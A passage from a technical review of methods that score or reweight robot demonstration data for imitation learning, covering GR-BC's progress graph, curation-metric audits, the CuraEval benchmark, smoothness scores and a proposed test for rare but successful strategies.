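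CUPID kept the demonstrations of picking up the bin because sliding it had failed. With an unaltered bin, sliding would presumably have succeeded, and the sliding demonstrations would have received credit. The policy never picked the bin up, so the demonstrations of picking it up would have received little credit, however good they were. CUPID can therefore identify common behaviour that is harmful, but it provides no evidence about strategies that the current policy doesn't use.

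Scoring data by outcomes also helps with misleading visual cues. In one task, a robot had to pull a book from a shelf, and one of two pulling motions appeared in the data mostly with a white background. The white background often led the original policy to choose that motion even when another book lay on top and would fall. CUPID rebalanced the data and raised the success rate from 44% to 84%.

### GR-BC: counting the steps to success

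The influence methods keep or delete whole demonstrations. *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) weights one-second pieces instead. Its method, GR-BC, uses demonstrations and the robot's own attempts, during which a person can take over with a hand controller. The only label is whether each attempt succeeded.

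GR-BC estimates how far every recorded state is from success by building a graph, a network of points joined by links:

1. Every 15th frame of each recording, or one every half second, becomes a point. So does each final state.
2. A link from each point to the next one in the same recording has a cost of 15, the number of frames between them.
3. Further links join points from different recordings that look alike. The points must be among each other's 20 nearest neighbours in all three camera views, and the gripper must be open in both or closed in both. The less alike they look, the higher the cost.
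4. All successful final states link to a shared goal at no cost. Failed ones don't.
5. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way of finding shortest paths, works backwards from the goal and gives every point its lowest cost R to reach success.

The progress score is p = 1 − R/R_max, limited to the range from 0 to 1, where R_max is a cost that 95% of the connected points don't exceed. For each piece of 30 frames, let Δ be the progress at the end minus the progress at the start, and let D be the largest drop below the starting value along the way. The weight is

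w = 1 + 0.5 tanh(20Δ) if Δ > 0.002 and D ≤ 0.03, and w = 0 otherwise.

The tanh function rises from 0 towards 1, so no weight can exceed 1.5. In one task, where R_max was 255, a piece that reduces the remaining cost from 150 to 120 gets a weight of 1.49, and one that reduces it only to 147 gets 1.12.

Suppose a successful recording contains an overshoot that raises the remaining cost from 60 to 75, followed by a correction that lowers it to 40. The overshoot gets a weight of zero, and the correction gets more than the normal weight. In a failed attempt to insert a graphics card, the approach to the slot can keep its weight, while the slip that ruined the attempt loses its weight. States with zero weight stay in the graph, where they can connect other recordings to success.

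This is one of the few methods that directly weight takeovers by what they achieved. Pieces of the robot's own behaviour just before a takeover received on average 42% of the weight of normal pieces. But the scores are available only between rounds of data collection, so the method doesn't remove the need to act on live advice before anyone knows its result.

GR-BC could also detect the pause that all ten cup operators share. If the graph links the start of one operator's pause to the end of another's, waiting doesn't bring success any closer, so it gets a weight of zero. Without such a link, the pause looks like progress because the recording gets nearer to its successful end. These links may be hard to form because the permitted visual distance shrinks where the scene barely changes.

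### How well GR-BC measures progress

Li and colleagues compared the graph with four learned models that estimate progress from video: ReWiND, SARM, Robo-Dopamine and RoboMeter. They used 30 successful and 30 failed attempts at each of four tasks: assembling a model, inserting a graphics card, tightening two screws and inserting a memory stick. Before any scores were calculated, an annotator marked 100 moments in successful attempts where the robot visibly moved away from its goal.

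| Method | Final progress, successes minus failures | Marked setbacks detected | Successes recognised | Failures recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReWiND | 0.003 | 0% | 30/30 | 1/30 |
| SARM | 0.24 | 48% | 26/30 | 14/30 |
| Robo-Dopamine | 0.29 | 59% | 29/30 | 8/30 |
| RoboMeter | 0.16 | 69% | 30/30 | 6/30 |
| GR-BC's graph | 0.97 | 92% | 30/30 | 30/30 |

The graph included the attempts used in this test. A successful attempt's last state connects to the goal by a zero-weight edge, which makes its final progress 1 by construction, so recognizing every success doesn't show that the scores work. Detecting setbacks is better evidence, because an attempt's outcome doesn't show where it went wrong.

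A separate test used a graph of 100 successful demonstrations to classify new attempts at tightening screws. It misclassified two of 18 successes and none of 17 failures. Only 13% of the states in the failed attempts had any path to the goal, so most of those states were rejected as unfamiliar. A good attempt that passed through equally unfamiliar states would look the same as a failure.

### Success rates

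GR-BC had the highest final success rate on all four tasks and reached 91% after a few rounds. On the graphics card task, Li and colleagues trained three general-purpose robot policies of different designs. After three rounds, their success rates were 92%, 93% and 35% with GR-BC, and 63%, 55% and 14% with equal weights.

Li and colleagues call the equal-weight version "DAgger-style", but no expert relabelled the robot's own actions, so this version cloned the robot's mistakes too. A comparison with cloning only the human takeovers, as Kelly and colleagues do, would show more clearly what the graph adds. GR-BC also beat two methods that weight data by learned estimates of value or progress, though one of those estimates was learned from successful demonstrations alone.

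Yin and Abbeel (2024), in *Offline Imitation Learning Through Graph Search and Retrieval*, had already used a graph to learn from poor demonstrations. Their method searches the graph for the best recorded action near each state and clones that action. Its success rates were 10% to 30% higher than those of the alternatives. GR-BC instead keeps the action someone took and scores it only by whether it helped.

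### Which unusual routes survive

GR-BC doesn't penalise a route for being rare. In the model-assembly task, the robot could grasp the part from the left or the right, and the successful endings formed two separate groups. Both groups link to the goal, so each state's progress depends on the nearest successful ending in either group. One successful recording is enough to give a new route a path to the goal.

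The first piece of a slower route can still get a weight of zero. Suppose the fastest known route from a fork takes 100 frames and another takes 160. After 30 frames on the slower route, 130 remain, compared with 100 at the fork, so this piece counts as a regression unless a link leads back to a faster path. The rest of the slower route keeps its weight, but the policy never learns to enter it from the fork. This matters if the slower route is safer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that shorter paths aren't necessarily safer or more robust, because the costs in the graph don't reflect force or the risk of a collision.

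States with no known path to success also get zero weight. If a robot explores a promising new route but fails near the end, and none of its states resembles a state on a successful path, GR-BC discards the whole attempt. A later success that passes through similar states can restore the weight, because the graph search runs again after each round. But the policy won't learn the route from the failed attempt alone, so someone may have to demonstrate it.

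Adding more links would give weight to more of these attempts but risk false connections. With links only within recordings, no state from a failed attempt could reach the goal, and 62% of all pieces had zero weight. Links between recordings connected 98% of those states to the goal and reduced the share of zero-weight pieces to 25%. When Li and colleagues dropped the gripper rule, 16% of the links between recordings joined an open-gripper state to a closed-gripper state, which could create a path that no robot can follow.

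### What the scores cost

Each method needs information beyond the demonstrations it scores:

| Method | Additional information | Main computing or robot time |
|---|---|---|
| ILMAR | At least one expert demonstration | Gradients through each policy update |
| CAIL | Rankings of a few demonstrations | Practice by the agent; about 5 hours per run on Ant and 39 on the real arm |
| QoQ | 10 to 20 good validation demonstrations, or attempts with known outcomes | A gradient for every training and validation pair |
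| CUPID | 25 attempts with known outcomes on real robots, 100 in simulation | About as much computation as training the policy |
| GR-BC | The outcome of every recording | 80 to 120 new attempts per round, with a person ready to take over |

GR-BC adds little computation to policy training. Processing the images for one task's graph took about a minute, while training the main policy took eight hours on four high-end graphics processors. QoQ reduces its computation by calculating gradients for only part of the network, which selected data about as accurately as using the whole network. Lee and colleagues replaced the validation demonstrations with 20 attempts by a weak policy, only five of which succeeded. They subtracted the scores based on the failures from those based on the successes, and the selected data still produced a better policy than the full dataset.

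## Controlled tests of whether quality scores improve the learned policy

A quality score is worth using only if it produces a better policy than equal weights or a simple rule would. To test this, experimenters need demonstrations of known quality, and the easiest way to get them is to create them deliberately.

### Manufactured imperfection and human data

Most discriminator studies mix data from a fully trained agent with data from its earlier checkpoints. The main results for 2IWIL, WGAIL and LEOS-IL come from such mixtures, and *Sample-efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) used CAIL's published code to build mixtures that were 25%, 50% or 75% optimal. The experimenter knows where every pair came from and can vary the optimal share. These tests can therefore show that a method finds the good data when its assumptions hold, but not whether human data meet those assumptions.

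A checkpoint chooses each action from the current state alone, while people also act on what they remember and intend, and differ from one another in strategy as well as skill. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) found in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* that these differences can reverse the ranking of methods. When the task was to move a drink can between bins, an offline reinforcement learning method called BCQ beat behaviour cloning on data from checkpoints (75.3% success against 64.7%), but behaviour cloning did better on demonstrations from six people (86.0% against 62.7%).

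Neither of those methods uses a discriminator, but Orsini and colleagues found a similar reversal when they compared ways of regularising one. Spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply a network's output can change, was among the best choices on every task with synthetic demonstrations, but a positive-unlabelled loss did better on the two tasks with human demonstrations.

Tests can also create imperfect demonstrations by adding noise to good actions. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* models a demonstrated action as a = a* + ε, where a* is the action the person meant to show and ε is the error. If ε averages zero in a given state, cloning many demonstrations cancels most of it, but more data won't cancel an error that everyone makes in the same direction.

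### Planted defects

In *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (June 2026), Bedi planted errors in demonstrations to test whether scores identify those that harm a policy or only those that look odd. ("Curation" here means scoring demonstrations and training on the best-scoring ones.) The demonstrations came from a program that picked up an object in a simple simulator and carried it to a goal, and Bedi altered 40% of them. In one set of tests, the defects were subtle: shaky actions, a tremor, a detour or an early end. In the other, the gripper opened on the way and dropped the object.

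Seven scores then ranked the demonstrations without access to the labels. For each score, Bedi trained cloned policies on 150 of the demonstrations it had kept and ran each policy 50 times, with three random seeds. "Detection" in the table is the probability that a random clean demonstration outscores a random defective one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 is perfectly wrong:

| Score | Detection, subtle | Success, subtle | Detection, dropped object | Success, dropped object |
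|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest (penalises unusual actions) | 0.97 | 71.3% | 0.54 | 35.3% |
| Nearest neighbours (penalises unusual states and actions) | 0.87 | not reported | 0.86 | 48.0% |
| Agreement with the average path | 0.53 | not reported | 0.76 | 37.3% |
| Length | 0.63 | 56.7% | 0.50 | 38.7% |
| Smoothness | 0.48 | 70.0% | 0.24 | 27.3% |
| Variation in actions | 0.00 | 41.3% | 0.47 | 30.7% |
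| Combined action features | 0.00 | 56.0% | 0.29 | 32.0% |
| No selection | – | 55.3% | – | 36.0% |
| Clean demonstrations only | – | 72.0% | – | 62.7% |

The isolation forest found the shaky demonstrations, whose actions are statistically unusual, and removing them recovered nearly all the lost performance. It did no better than chance at finding demonstrations in which an object was dropped, because a single wrong gripper command hardly changes the statistics of a demonstration's actions. Only the two scores that also used states detected these demonstrations. Their detection rates were similar, but using one recovered 12 of the 27 points lost, while using the other recovered almost none.

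For the subtle defects, success rates had a standard deviation across seeds of up to 20 points, so small differences mean little. For example, the combined score ranked nearly every defective demonstration above every clean one, yet the policy trained with it did about as well as one trained without selection.

Bedi's second study, *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy*, used a more realistic simulator with 16 clean demonstrations and 64 in which the object was dropped. At first, five scores separated the two groups perfectly, but only because they were measuring length. The defective recordings ran to the 500-step limit, while the clean ones ended after about 325 steps. After Bedi cut every recording to 324 steps, detection by the isolation forest fell from 1.00 to 0.44.

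Of the remaining detectors, the time at which the gripper opened had the highest detection score, 0.80, but the policy trained with it succeeded only 13.3% of the time. Similarity to the average clean trajectory had a detection score of 0.64, and its policy succeeded 90.0% of the time. A policy trained on all the demonstrations succeeded 3.3% of the time, compared with 93.3% for one trained on only the clean demonstrations.

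Which defective demonstrations remain apparently matters a great deal, because purity can't explain these differences. Each score kept 60 of the 80 demonstrations, so even a perfect ranking would have left 44 defective ones. However, three seeds are too few to rule out chance.

Three of the scores in that study compared demonstrations with a clean reference set, much as a discriminator uses a trusted set. Policies learned using these scores succeeded 90.0%, 58.9% and 3.3% of the time, so access to trusted data evidently did not guarantee a useful score.

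A third study, *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help* (Bedi, 2026), scored the approach, descent, lift and transport separately and averaged the four rankings. This strategy was not the best on any of three tasks. Only the lift contained the defect, so the one informative ranking had a quarter of the weight.

Averaging a discriminator's scores over a whole demonstration would cause the same dilution. If 315 pairs score 0.8 and the ten that ruin the attempt score 0.1, the average is still 0.78. Weighting each pair separately avoids this.

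That study also shows that such comparisons can be unstable. On the second task, five training runs with a single score succeeded 90%, 3%, 0%, 97% and 100% of the time. They averaged 58%, below the 64% for training on all the contaminated data.

### Natural variation among operators

Differences between real operators are less clear-cut than planted defects, whose effects are known. *CuraEval*, published in October 2026, used robomimic, a collection of human demonstrations recorded by Mandlekar and colleagues. Each task had 300 successful demonstrations from operators of three skill levels, and the selectors kept 25%, 50% or 75% of them. On each task, all policies of the same type received the same number of training updates. The main comparisons involved 267 training runs and 44,100 test attempts.

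The study compared each selection with a random subset of the same size and with all 300 demonstrations. This separates two claims that are easy to confuse: that a score picks better data than chance, and that discarding data helps at all. The table shows success rates for placing a square nut on a peg with Diffusion Policy, which reached 79.7% with all the data:

| Selection | 25% kept | 50% kept | 75% kept |
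|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 62.5% | 70.7% | 76.3% |
| Shortest demonstrations | 63.0% | 76.5% | 80.4% |
| Lowest jerk (abrupt changes of acceleration) | not tested | 77.6% | 79.0% |
| Lowest spectral power of positions | 66.0% | 76.0% | 79.6% |
| Lowest spectral power of velocities | not tested | 72.8% | 82.4% |
| Spectral arc length (smoothness) | 63.3% | 75.8% | 80.7% |
| CUPID | 62.8% | 77.2% | 82.0% |
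| Geometric variety | 41.7% | 68.5% | 77.0% |

When many selectors are tested, one is likely to look good by chance, so the study applied Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. Three selections still beat the random subset: the shortest half, the half with the least jerk, and the 75% with the lowest velocity power. None beat training on all the data, either on this task or on the other main task. The 95% confidence interval for velocity power ran from 0.9 points worse than training on all the data to 6.4 points better, so useful gains remain possible.

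The variety score, which favours demonstrations whose paths add most to the range of shapes in the dataset, did worst. When it selected 25% of the demonstrations, 51 came from the less skilled operators and only two from the most skilled. The resulting policy performed well below the policies trained on each of the three random subsets. Unusual paths were often clumsy, so a developer can't fix a discriminator's bias against rare behaviour by favouring unusual demonstrations.

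The experiment also produced an apparent gain that disappeared under a second evaluation protocol. Under the first protocol, which reported each run's best checkpoint based on 50 attempts, keeping the shortest 75% of demonstrations raised success from 76.7% to 86.7%. The second protocol tested the final checkpoint from the same training runs, using 200 attempts and a common set of random starting conditions. Success was then 80.5% with all the data and 79.5% with the selection. For BC-RNN, a gain of 6.7 points similarly became a loss of 1.0 point.

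Success rates measured over fifty attempts are noisy, and reporting the best of several biases the result upward. If ten checkpoints all had a true success rate of 80%, the best score would average about 88%. This bias can't be the whole explanation, because the full-data result for Diffusion Policy rose under the stricter protocol. The study changed three things at once, so its results don't show which one mattered.

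### Smoothness and spectral scores

Other studies report large gains from some of these scores. Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, rank demonstrations by the total spectral power of the gripper's positions, on the theory that novices' jerky corrections add power at high frequencies. They tested the score on robomimic and on Layman2, which has 300 demonstrations per task from 15 novices. Keeping the best half had the following effect on policies that received exact object positions:

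| Task | Demonstrators | All data | Best half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can | robomimic operators | 91% | 100% |
| Nut | robomimic operators | 87% | 90% |
| Can | Novices | 31% | 86% |
| Nut | Novices | 44% | 79% |

In another test, five older adults each gave 15 to 20 demonstrations of opening a microwave. Sojib and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5, a general-purpose robot policy, separately for each person. Dropping the worst-scoring 40% of demonstrations raised average success from 15% to 38%, with 20 attempts per policy.

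The theory behind the score doesn't hold, however. *CuraEval* shows that summing the power over all frequencies gives

W = Σ_k |X(k)|² = T Σ_t |x(t)|² = T² · (mean of |x(t)|²),

where x(t) is the gripper's position at step t, X(k) is its Fourier transform and T is the number of steps. Shuffling the positions into a random order would leave W unchanged, so it can't measure smoothness. Within a task, the mean squared position hardly varies, so the ranking is almost exactly a ranking by length. On the nut task, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.999 and selected the same 150 demonstrations.

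Sojib and colleagues didn't train policies on random subsets or on the shortest demonstrations, so the results don't show that the spectral calculation improves on selecting demonstrations by duration alone. The gains could still be real, since novices' long recordings tend to contain more trial and error, and removing them may help a great deal.

*Learning from the Best* (Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui, 2026) uses two smoothness scores. Spectral arc length (SAL) measures how jagged the frequency spectrum of the gripper's speed is. Trajectory-envelope distance (TED) measures how far a movement strays from a smoothed copy of itself, with breaks wherever the gripper opens or closes. On a two-armed transport task, training on the best 50 of 300 demonstrations by SAL raised success from 39% to 55%. On the nut task, success was 72% with 50 demonstrations selected by SAL and 75% with 50 selected by TED,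 compared with 76% for all 300.

Kulkarni and colleagues compared TED with random selection on a real robot. For pushing a block, training on 100 demonstrations selected with TED from a set of 200 gave 88% success, compared with 59% for random subsets and 68% for all 200. Each policy had 25 attempts, so the policy trained on TED's selection succeeded only five more times than the one trained on all the data.

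In *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success*, Bassi (2026) found that SAL separated the best operators from the worst on the can task with a detection score of 0.95, but demonstration length alone reached 0.96. Among demonstrations of similar length, SAL fell to 0.63, while plain jerk, which SAL was meant to improve on, rose from 0.58 to 0.90. This comparison included only seven demonstrations from the worst operators, but a second task showed the same pattern.

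Bassi then used 3,900 attempts, 18.4% of them successful, from checkpoints of a trained agent. Every recording lasted 150 steps, so length gave no information about quality. Policies trained by behaviour cloning succeeded 36.0% of the time with a random half of the data, 24.0% with the half that TED ranked higher, and 89.2% with only the successful attempts. Each figure is an average over ten seeds.

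TED did harm because a successful grasp required a large, decisive movement, which differs more from its smoothed copy than the hovering near the can seen in many failures. As a result, a minority of good demonstrations scored worse than the common failures. Kulkarni and colleagues designed their scores for data with failures already removed, so Bassi's test goes beyond the use they recommend.

The effect of selecting demonstrations can depend on the policy being trained. Selecting those with low jerk made no clear difference to Bassi's cloned policies, but it raised Diffusion Policy's success rate to 21.2%, compared with 11.6% for training on a random half of the demonstrations.

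Differences in data and baselines help explain much of the disagreement between these studies. The largest gains came from novices' data, which contained long struggles, while robomimic's operators had completed the task in every demonstration that *CuraEval* used. Selection also looks better when compared with a random subset than with all the data, because discarding data can itself hurt performance. On the nut task, removing a random half lowered performance by nine points.

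The amount of data removed matters for the same reason. In *CuraEval*, SAL beat the random subset by five points at 50% but by less than one at 25%. Some differences between studies remain unexplained. For example, training on all the data gave 87% on the nut task in Sojib and colleagues' experiments and 79.7% in *CuraEval*, though the two used different software and data splits. No comparable study has retested SAL on the transport task, where Kulkarni and colleagues found their largest simulated gain.

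### What carries over to discriminators

None of the scores in these tests comes from a trained discriminator. Length, jerk, SAL, TED and spectral power are fixed formulas. The isolation forest and nearest-neighbour scores measure how unusual a demonstration is, and CUPID estimates a demonstration's influence on success. So the results don't show how DWBC or ISW-BC would perform on the same data, but several of the problems also apply to those methods.

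A discriminator that scores single pairs has no information about a recording's length, but it can still detect speed. If the trusted operators work fast, it may learn to give higher scores to large movements per step, in which case its scores would again reflect speed rather than skill. Bassi's check works here too. Among demonstrations of similar length, the scores should still separate skilled operators from unskilled ones.

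For weighting, the equivalent of the random-subset control is to shuffle the weights among the demonstrations before training. If the resulting policy does as well as the one trained with the original weights, the benefit came from uneven weighting itself, not from the scores.

Tests should also check whether quality scores are stable across training runs. In *CuraEval*, three separately trained scoring policies for CUPID produced rankings with correlations of only 0.16 to 0.31. Discriminators trained from different random seeds might disagree just as much, particularly when the trusted set is small.

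### Discarding compared with down-weighting

Nearly all these tests discard low-scoring demonstrations, whereas most discriminator methods give them less weight. Few studies compare the two approaches directly. *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations with Self-Supervision for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) uses both, discarding segments that score below 0.9 and weighting the others by their scores. If scores can't exceed 1, the remaining weights differ by at most 11%, so the scores affect training almost entirely through the threshold.

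Kulkarni and colleagues used smoothness as a continuous weight to decide how much to train on each of seven robot datasets. The resulting proportions closely matched those of an existing method that learns them during training. Kulkarni and colleagues didn't report how well policies trained with those proportions performed.

The CIQL experiment with human demonstrations comes closest to comparing weighting with deletion. Weighting raised success by 3.3 percentage points more than deleting noisy pairs did. The weighted version also gave the noisiest pairs a weight of zero, so the difference came from giving the remaining pairs different weights.

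Whether to keep poor data depends on the learner. Mandlekar and colleagues took 100 nut demonstrations from their two best operators and added 100 from their two worst, weighting them all equally. Success rose from 66.0% to 73.3% for BC-RNN but fell from 58.7% to 46.7% for plain behaviour cloning. Discarding the poor half after testing only plain behaviour cloning would therefore have lowered BC-RNN's success rate. Down-weighting the poor demonstrations might have suited both learners, but they didn't test it.

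A fair comparison also has to control how strongly each method suppresses low-scoring data. With perfect scores for the 16 clean and 64 defective demonstrations from Bedi's second study, keeping the best 60 would leave a dataset that is 73% defective. Giving each defective demonstration a weight of 0.1 would reduce their share of the total weight to 29%. Weighting does better here only because the filter discards too few demonstrations, since discarding all 64 defective ones would reduce their share to zero.

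One solution is to match the effective sample size, which is about 30 for those weights. If only the best 30 demonstrations are kept, 14 of those 30 (47%) are defective. Weighting also has an advantage when the scores are imperfect, because a good demonstration with a bad score keeps a tenth of its influence instead of losing all of it.

### A test with good but rare demonstrations

These experiments don't test the case that matters most for a discriminator, which is a good demonstration that uses a rare strategy. In Bedi's first study, one program produced all the clean demonstrations and did the task only one way. *CuraEval* didn't label strategies. The CUPID experiment with the altered bin came closer, but a third of its demonstrations used the less common strategy, which is too many to call it rare.

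A suitable test would cross quality with frequency. For the cup task, a dataset of 400 demonstrations might look like this:

| | Good | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 200 usual grasps | 160 grasps after a long pause |
| Rare | 20 approaches from behind that succeed | 20 approaches from the side that knock the cup over |

The trusted set would contain ten more usual grasps. The pauses should come from real novices, because added noise is too easy to recognise. Every operator should contribute to all four groups using the same camera and controls, so that the discriminator can't identify a group by its source.

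The first step is to compare the weights of the two rare groups. If the weights are equal, the discriminator is measuring rarity. If the successful approaches get more weight, perhaps because they end in the same grasp as the trusted demonstrations, the score contains some information about quality. Repeating the test with one rare success in the trusted set would show how much a single example helps.

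The experimenter would then train policies on the trusted set alone and on the full dataset with each of four weightings: the discriminator's weights, the same weights shuffled, equal weights, and weights based on the true labels. Training another policy after discarding data, at the same effective sample size, would test whether down-weighting works better than discarding. The experimenter should test each policy on the cup task with the usual approach open and with it blocked.

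Those two results have to be kept separate. If something blocks the usual approach in 5% of attempts, a policy that can no longer use the rare approach loses at most five percentage points of average success. Bassi's experiments could barely detect a difference of that size with ten seeds. An earlier version with five seeds seemed to show that every score did harm, but the extra runs didn't support this for SAL and jerk. The experimenter should therefore fix the checkpoint, the number of seeds and the number of attempts in advance.

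A discriminator would pass if it gave the rare successes clearly more weight than the rare failures, and if the policy trained with its scores paused less at the handle and could still pick up the cup when the usual approach was blocked.
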